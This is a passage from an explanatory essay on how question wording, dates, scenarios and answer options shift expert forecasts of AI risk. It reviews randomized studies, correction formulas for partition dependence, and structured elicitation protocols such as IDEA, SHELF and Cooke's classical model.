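The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a date alone changes people's expectations. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes their study, which was published in *The Journal of Politics*. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, and each was given a different year for the change (2026, 2030 or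 2060). The fourth received no date.

Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and stated how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for policies such as limits on automation. The date had little effect on when people expected job losses and almost none on their policy views. The three groups that had read a date, taken together, were modestly more worried.

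The university calls the effects slight or modest but doesn't give their size. It also describes the effect on worry inconsistently, saying that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious but that only the 2060 date raised worry significantly. The researchers suggest that 2060 may have seemed more believable than 2026, but the result could also be noise. With about 610 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be nearly 6 percentage points for a yes-or-no answer. One date could easily reach statistical significance while another with a similar effect didn't.

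The earliest and latest dates were 34 years apart, so a strong anchoring effect should have separated the groups' answers about expected job losses. The effect was weak, perhaps partly because the text gave a date for AI in general, while the questions were about particular jobs. A nurse can believe that powerful AI will arrive in 2026 and still expect hospitals to employ her for decades. An anchor should have more effect when it answers the same question the forecaster is asked, as the list of earlier risk estimates did in the 2022 tournament.

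Neither experiment gave people a text like *AI 2027*, which has characters, a sequence of causes and two endings. Experts might react differently even to the same text. They already know more of the arguments, but they are also more likely to work through a scenario in detail, which raised the probabilities that Tetlock's political experts gave. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration hardly changed their forecasts after reading essays on AI risk, but the study had no comparison group that didn't read them.

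The direct evidence therefore comes from studies of the public, who saw short arguments and dates, and of students and political experts, who worked with scenarios about other subjects. A randomized test on AI forecasters would now need a new scenario, because many of them have already read *AI 2027* and would remember it even if assigned to the control group.

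## Protocols for detecting and correcting framing shifts

To learn whether a text like *AI 2027* changes expert forecasts, an organizer has to estimate what the same experts would have said without reading it. The organizer can compare experts who read it with experts who didn't, or compare each expert's answers before and after reading. If there is a shift, the organizer can correct the answers with arithmetic or change the procedure to make the next shift smaller.

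### Comparing wordings and scenarios

The simplest design randomly splits a panel in half and gives each half a different wording of the same question. AI Impacts found its 17-year gap between question formats this way. The design works for any fault in the wording, even one whose cause nobody understands, but it needs a lot of people. Suppose forecasts of a catastrophe typically differ from the average by 20 percentage points. With 170 people in each group, an organizer has a four-in-five chance of detecting a 6-point effect. Detecting a 3-point effect with the same probability requires about 700 people in each group, which AI Impacts has but LEAP doesn't.

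If everyone gives a forecast before and after reading a scenario, a smaller panel is enough to measure the scenario's effect, because one person's two answers usually differ less than two people's answers do. If the changes vary by about 6 points from person to person, 170 people are enough to estimate the average change to within about 1 point. But the first answer affects the second. Some people will repeat it to look consistent, while others will change it because they think the organizer expects them to. A few will change their minds because they have had longer to think.

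Comparison groups help with these problems. One group can read an unrelated text of the same length, and another can read an equally detailed scenario that points the other way. The figures here are invented:

| What the group reads | Forecast before | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated text | 10% | 11% |
| A scenario in which AI causes a catastrophe | 10% | 15% |
| A scenario in which people prevent one | 10% | 8% |

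Answering the question a second time accounts for 1 point of the change, so the catastrophe scenario raised forecasts by 4 points and the prevention scenario lowered them by 3. An organizer who tested only the catastrophe scenario would have missed that the prevention scenario lowers forecasts almost as much as the catastrophe scenario raises them.

The table still doesn't show whether panelists changed their forecasts because they learned something or because a scenario was vivid. To help tell these apart, the organizer can have the two scenario groups swap texts and forecast again, so that everyone in them has read the same two scenarios. If the group that read about the catastrophe first ends at 13 percent and the other at 10, the 3-point gap can't come from a difference in information, so it is a framing effect. If both groups end at 12 percent, learning becomes more plausible, though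 the two scenarios could also have swayed both groups equally.

At LEAP's rate of about $167 per expert survey, three groups of 170 would cost about $85,000. Someone also has to write two scenarios with a similar number of dates, characters and causes. People who believe in each future should probably write the scenario for it, since an organizer may unintentionally make one less convincing.

### Hundreds of wordings at once

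Language models can answer far more versions of a question than a human panel can. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* (2026), Crainic, Yee and Koh had six models answer three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, in place of human respondents. They varied the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the style of the instructions, the number of worked examples and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. They tested 600 of the 2,592 possible combinations.

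They then measured how much of the variation in the answers each choice explained. On gun control, the framing explained the most, at 16 percent, followed by the choice of model, at 6.5 percent. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most. An organizer therefore can't use one topic to predict how sensitive the answers on another will be to these choices.

When the prompt changed, the difference between the parties kept the same direction in 95 percent of cases on two questions and 83 percent on the third. But on the well-posed questions, the difference was 1.7 to 2.2 times as large in the models' answers as among real voters. A result can therefore keep its direction across hundreds of wordings and still be the wrong size. For a human panel, a test like this is most useful for finding wordings that might cause problems, which the organizer can then try on people.

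When tests are easy to run, it is also easy to find whatever result one is looking for. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment, varying factors such as the model, the instructions and the treatment of extreme answers. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and in others the answers moved away from the anchor. A researcher could have supported any of these conclusions by choosing which versions to publish.

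Vaccaro recommends that researchers register the full set of wordings and models in advance, report every result, and disclose how many prompts they tried beforehand. Other researchers have argued that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that the low cost makes registration necessary, because nothing else discourages people from running versions until one gives the result they want. The same advice would suit organizers of human panels, who often pilot several wordings and publish only one.

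Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a difference between two wordings may be noise. *Fake Date Tests* (2026), a paper on economic forecasting, sets out a formal check in which the researcher collects many forecasts under each prompt, summarizes each set and compares the summaries. If the prompts differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, the gap between the summaries should shrink towards zero as the number of forecasts grows. If it doesn't, the wording is affecting the answers.

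### Correcting for the number of answer options

When researchers understand how a fault works, they can sometimes undo it with arithmetic. Partition dependence, the pull towards an equal share for each answer option, is the best candidate. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a stated probability as a weighted combination of what the person believes and an equal split among the options:

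stated probability = *w* × belief + (1 − *w*) × the event's share of the options

With *w* at 1, the person states exactly what she believes, and with *w* at 0, she splits her answer equally.

The formula has two unknowns, so the organizer needs two answers. Suppose a forecaster puts a catastrophe at 9.5 percent when it is one of two options. When the organizer splits it into three kinds of catastrophe and leaves "no catastrophe" as the fourth option, her answers for the three kinds total 12 percent. Catastrophe's equal share is 50 percent on the first form and 75 percent on the second:

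9.5 = *w* × belief + (1 − *w*) × 50

12 = *w* × belief + (1 − *w*) × 75

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the belief:

2.5 = (1 − *w*) × 25, so *w* = 0.9

belief = (9.5 − 0.1 × 50) / 0.9 = 5

Her corrected forecast is 5 percent, so the form supplied almost half of her original answer.

This result depends above all on the assumption that splitting the event taught her nothing. If one of the three kinds was new to her, she had good reason to raise her forecast. Her two answers fit each of these stories equally well:

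| Weight on her belief (*w*) | Belief before the split | Belief after the split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.95 | 7.4% | 8.7% |
| 1.00 | 9.5% | 12.0% |

In the last row she has no bias. She believed 9.5 percent, then moved to 12 percent because she learned something. The correction would wrongly change her answer to 5 percent.

An organizer could guard against this by splitting the event in a way that adds no information, such as "a catastrophe in an odd-numbered year" and "a catastrophe in an even-numbered year". Catastrophe would then account for two of the three options. With *w* at 0.9 and a belief of 5 percent, the formula gives a total of 11.2 percent for catastrophe, while a forecaster without the bias would stay at 9.5 percent. The test takes little effort, although people may treat an unusual list differently from a natural one.

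The calculation also assumes that *w* is the same on both forms, but there is evidence against that. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (Suleymanov, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which 308 Berkeley students estimated how many heads would come up in ten tosses of a fair coin. The paper's rival model raises each belief to a power, λ, and rescales the results to total 100 percent. When λ is 1, people report their beliefs accurately. Lower values pull the answers towards equal shares, and higher values exaggerate the differences between them.

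| How the question divided the ten tosses | Best-fitting λ |
|---|---|
| Eleven options, one for each number of heads | 0.82 |
| Five options: 0–3, 4, 5, 6 and 7–10 | 2.17 |
| Three options: 0–4, 5 and 6–10 | 0.05 |
| Two options: one given number, or any other | 0.70 |

With three options, the students gave almost equal shares, but with five they exaggerated the differences between options. Suleymanov suggests that people are more confident about some divisions than others. If so, an organizer can't estimate the pull toward equal shares on one form and apply that estimate to a very different one. The estimate also varies with the respondents. A single λ for all the questions was 0.69 for the students but 0.23 for visitors to a food court in Pittsburgh.

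The two models give matching results for the forecaster in the example. If she considers the three kinds of catastrophe equally likely, Suleymanov's formula gives λ = 0.76 and a belief of 4.9 percent. The models differ most for rare events, whose probabilities are already the hardest to elicit. In the linear model with *w* at 0.9, nobody can answer a yes-or-no question with less than 5 percent, because the equal share alone contributes that much. LEAP's median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.3 percent chance, which would require *w* to be at least 0.994 and leave little to correct. Suleymanov's formula, with λ still at 0.76, would reduce the same 0.3 percent to about 0.05 percent.

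The correction also magnifies small errors. If the forecaster rounds 9.5 percent to 10, her corrected belief rises from 5 to 6.5 percent. An error of 1 point in the difference between the two answers changes the result by about 2 points. With separate groups of 170 people, the margin of error on that difference would be about 4 points, more than the 2.5-point difference in the example.

When the same people answer both questions, their first answer carries over to the second. A forecaster who said 9.5 percent might simply divide 9.5 points among the three kinds of catastrophe. The totals would match, the formula would give *w* = 1, and the bias would go unnoticed. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) accounts for carryover by giving previous answers their own weights in the formula. An analyst then needs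 several questions that divide the possibilities differently to estimate all the weights.

The researchers found that the size of the bias depends on the order of the questions and whether they share a page. A project report on Grantome, a site that collects grant records, describes tests of this approach on students and web survey respondents. Better layouts reduced both partition dependence and carryover but eliminated neither, so the researchers consider the statistical correction useful even for a well-designed form.

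There is less evidence that correcting for partition dependence makes forecasts more accurate. The report describes recovering people's beliefs, but not checking the corrected forecasts against outcomes. The same project did check its correction for a different fault, the tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. The researchers asked experts about quantities with known values, calculated how much to widen each expert's ranges, and tested the correction on answers they had not used to calculate it. The adjusted ranges contained the true value at closer to the stated rate.

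Clemen and Ulu's model also suggests a simpler method for forecasts of dates, which is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each date and subtract the answers. Say a forecaster believes the chances that AI will reach some milestone by 2030, by 2040 and by 2050 are 10, 30 and 50 percent, and her *w* is 0.8. She states 18, 34 and 50 percent. The equal share adds 10 points to every answer, so subtraction cancels it out. Each decade gets 16 points, which correctly shows that she considers the two decades equally likely, although each figure is still only 0.8 times her belief. Clemen and Ulu base their own method on a property of this kind, called interior additivity. They say their evidence that the method reduces partition dependence is preliminary.

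### Changing what forecasters consider

Other remedies try to prevent a shift by changing what people think about before they answer.

An organizer can show forecasters both a list of routes to a catastrophe and a list of ways to prevent one, since the first tends to raise forecasts and the second tends to lower them. The AI Impacts experiment with the American public suggests that adding the other side changes people's answers, but it doesn't suggest that the answers become more accurate.

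Balance is also hard to achieve. If the organizer turns three dangers and three safeguards into six answer options, an even split across them gives catastrophe 50 percent, which is far too high for a rare event. It is safer to put both lists in the reading material and ask for a single probability of catastrophe. The items should be of similar quality, because far-fetched examples can make a whole category seem less likely. The main drawback is that panelists have more to read.

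The organizer can ask people to **consider the opposite** by writing down why their first answer might be wrong. This takes only a few minutes and is meant to counteract the habit of testing one hypothesis and neglecting its alternatives. Psychologists have found in laboratory tasks that it can reduce overconfidence and anchoring. For very small probabilities, though, it may introduce its own bias. Someone who starts at 0.1 percent has almost no room to move down, so reasons for doubt will mostly push her estimate up. The number of reasons requested could also matter. In the experiment with the fictitious illness, students who struggled to picture the symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it. A forecaster who struggles to find a tenth objection may likewise decide that her first answer was right.

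A forecaster who starts from a base rate first finds out how often similar events have happened, then adjusts for what is different this time. This should help people who judge how likely an event is by how vivid it seems. In the 2022 tournament, a formula that only extended the current trend did at least as well as individual forecasters on the questions that have resolved.

For unprecedented events, the choice of comparison period can determine the forecast. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard method, the chance of an event in the next *m* years after *n* years without one is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Humanity has survived the 81 years since the first nuclear test, so counting from that test gives a 74/156, or 47 percent, chance of extinction by 2100. Counting from the origin of our species about 300,000 years ago gives 0.025 percent. The two estimates differ by a factor of about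 1,900, so an organizer who supplied only one of them would be anchoring the panel.

Language models don't seem to gain much from the instruction. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested models' predictions of economic study results under three prompts. One asked the models to organize the relevant literature into a reference class, and another asked them to consider a mixture of scenarios. Neither made the models consistently more accurate than the original prompt did. The models may already have been doing these things unprompted, so the result is weak evidence about people who don't.

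**Reference scales for rare events.** A list of familiar risks, from a coin toss to a lightning strike, helps people express probabilities far below 1 percent. But the list can also anchor their answers, as may have happened when the public's median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million. To test for this, an organizer can randomly split a panel in half and give one group a scale from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10,000 and the other a scale from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million. If the second group's estimates are lower, the scale is anchoring the answers.

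Researchers could also test a scale on risks with known frequencies, such as rare accidents. If people who use it come closer to the true figures than people who type a percentage, that is a reason to trust it a little more on AI. This requires a few extra questions. No published test appears to show which scale makes experts' forecasts of AI risk more accurate.

### IDEA

Structured protocols combine several remedies in a fixed order. IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe how to run it:

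1. **Investigate.** A varied group of experts clarifies what the questions mean. Each person then privately gives the lowest plausible probability, the highest and a best guess. For quantities, they also say how confident they are that the truth lies in their range.
2. **Discuss.** The experts see each other's estimates. A facilitator helps them resolve different readings of the question and examine the evidence, without asking them to agree.
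3. **Estimate.** Everyone privately gives a second set of answers.
4. **Aggregate.** The analyst combines these mathematically, for example by averaging them.

The order of the questions in the first step is deliberate. People who think about the lowest and highest values first have to consider evidence in both directions before they settle on a best guess, so this works as a mild version of considering the opposite. The discussion addresses ambiguity, which no arithmetic can correct. If LEAP's panelists had talked about the question on slow, moderate and rapid progress, they might have discovered that some were forecasting votes and others probabilities. (Titotal's separate questions about belief and the panel's verdict would deal with that problem in the wording itself.)

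Under IDEA, experts also see background information only after the first round, because they may anchor on it. LEAP gave panelists an outdated figure for the use of generative AI at work before they forecast. Under IDEA, they would have answered once without the figure. The organizer could then have seen how far their forecasts moved after they read it, although the discussion would have affected the second answers too.

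*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes the main field test, on the Great Barrier Reef. The researchers randomly divided 76 people into eight groups. Participants forecast 14 quantities, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish and the number of stranded turtles, and the researchers later compared the answers with monitoring data. The groups' combined estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and the second round improved both individual and group judgments. This is good evidence for aggregation and discussion, but it doesn't isolate the effect of asking for the lowest and highest values first, because everyone used that format.

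*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) tested IDEA on a task closer to forecasting research. Five groups of five people judged whether 25 findings in the social and behavioural sciences had held up when other scientists repeated the studies. Their probability estimates were on the right side of 50 percent for 84 percent of the findings. In earlier projects, surveys and prediction markets (where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens) scored between 58 and 86 percent. Those projects used different findings, some of which may have been harder, and no group judged the same 25 under another protocol.

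Success in one field also may not carry over to another. Wintle and colleagues cite a study in which 73 percent of experts' forecasts predicted that cancer biology experiments would replicate, but none of the five experiments did.

IDEA is fairly cheap because it can run by email. Hemming and colleagues estimate two weeks to four months of preparation, then two to six weeks for up to 20 or 30 questions. They recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions a day for in-person sessions. A standing panel could probably use IDEA for its most important question but not for every question in every survey.

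*Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* applied the IDEA protocol to AI and human enhancement. Its 33 participants, from fields including computer science, philosophy and the armed forces, proposed emerging issues, scored them, discussed them and scored them again. The scores rank issues for attention, so they can't be checked against outcomes and don't test the protocol's accuracy.

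### The Sheffield framework

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) asks a small group of experts to agree on one probability distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible value of a quantity is. It addresses two faults: experts may start from different facts, and a single best guess hides how unsure they are. A typical session runs as follows:

1. The organizers prepare a dossier of evidence, and everyone reads it.
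2. Each expert privately gives a plausible range for the quantity, then a median that the true value is equally likely to fall above or below. They also give quartiles, which divide each half into two equally likely parts.
3. A facilitator fits a curve to each person's answers and shows the curves to the group.
4. The experts explain their differences and discuss the evidence.
5. They agree on a curve that a rational, impartial observer might hold after listening to the whole discussion.
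6. The facilitator shows them what the curve implies, such as the chance of exceeding some value, and they revise it if it looks wrong.

SHELF and IDEA treat background material in opposite ways. A shared dossier ensures that everyone has the basic facts, but everyone can also anchor on the same number. Because SHELF seeks agreement, it also gives confident speakers more influence than private second estimates would. The impartial observer is meant to limit this influence, because an expert can accept a curve as a fair summary of the discussion without giving up her own view.

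There is less evidence that SHELF improves accuracy than there is for the other two protocols. People mostly use it when data are missing, so there is often no later measurement to compare with the result. It can also take a trained facilitator and the whole group a day to settle a few quantities.

The closest SHELF has come to AI so far is using language models as the experts. In a 2025 trial, ten models read dossiers and answered SHELF questions about the length of giant squid and deaths from air pollution. All ten gave coherent first estimates, but when the protocol required them to check their answers, about half sometimes changed the numbers in ways that contradicted their own reasoning. An organizer would need to inspect the revisions as well as the first answers, at least with that protocol.

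### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model deals with the fact that some experts judge uncertainty much better than others, which seniority and reputation don't reliably reveal. It gives more weight to those who do well on test questions:

1. The analyst writes questions from the experts' field whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts don't.
2. For each test question and each question of interest, every expert gives three values. They expect the truth to fall below the first 5 percent of the time, below the second 50 percent of the time and below the third 95 percent of the time.
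3. The analyst scores each expert's calibration (how well these percentages match what happened) and information (how narrow the ranges are).
4. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.
5. The analyst combines the experts' distributions for the questions of interest using these weights.

For the calibration score, the analyst counts how many true answers fell into each of the four intervals that the three values create. A perfectly calibrated expert should have 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of them there. If *s* is the share that actually fell into an interval, *p* is the expected share and there are *N* test questions, the analyst calculates

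2*N* × the sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the four intervals

and then asks how often a well-calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. That probability is the score.

Suppose there are 20 test questions. One expert's intervals contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers, exactly as expected, so she scores 1. A second expert's contain 4, 6, 6 and 4. Eight answers fall outside his 90 percent ranges instead of the expected two, so he scores 0.006. Even if his ranges are narrow enough to give him twice her information score, his weight is 0.012 times hers, or about 1 percent of the total.

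Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 studies that found that weighting experts by their performance can improve group judgments further. The most convincing tests of this set the weights on some test questions and score the combined forecast on the rest, because experts may have earned high weights through luck.

These weights can't remove a framing effect that shifts every expert's answers equally. They help only if some experts resist the effect and the test questions use the same format, so that those experts score better.

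None of the main AI panels, from AI Impacts to LEAP and the MIT Delphi study, weights its members this way. The 2022 tournament illustrates how much the results would depend on which test questions were used. The experts did better on its AI questions, so weights based on those would probably move a combined estimate of extinction from AI towards the experts' figure. Weights based on all the resolved questions, which are also defensible, would give more influence to the superforecasters' much lower figure.

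### When a correction removes information

The way a question is presented sometimes carries real information, which these corrections can discard. If a panel of specialists lists three routes to a catastrophe, a forecaster can reasonably infer that people who know the subject take each one seriously. Participants in the fault-tree study may have trusted the diagram for the same reason. An analyst who attributes the whole rise from 9.5 to 12 percent to partition dependence ignores the possibility that forecasters made this reasonable inference.

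Suleymanov's coin-toss analysis partly supports this kind of correction. He estimated the students' beliefs from the yes-or-no questions alone, and those estimates helped his model fit their answers to the questions with three, five and eleven options. The corrected figures therefore seem to capture something the students really believed. But those beliefs still overstated the chance of exactly five heads and of extreme results, so a correction can recover a belief without producing an accurate forecast.

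Only resolved questions can show which figure is closer to the truth. An organizer could ask about many short-term events on two forms that divide the possible outcomes differently, estimate the correction from half of the questions, and score both the raw and corrected forecasts on the other half. Suppose the raw forecasts are all 9.5 percent and the corrected ones all 5 percent. With 100 scored questions, about 9 or 10 events should happen if the raw figure is right and 5 if the corrected one is, but chance variation could easily be as large as that difference. With 400, the expected numbers are 38 and 20, which would usually be far enough apart to show which figure is closer if the events were independent.

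Events in AI often aren't independent, so the test would need even more questions. At LEAP's pace of five or six questions a month, asking 400 would take about six years. An organizer could finish sooner by including questions from other fields, but would then have to assume that the answer options shift forecasts about AI as much as they shift forecasts about elections or the weather.
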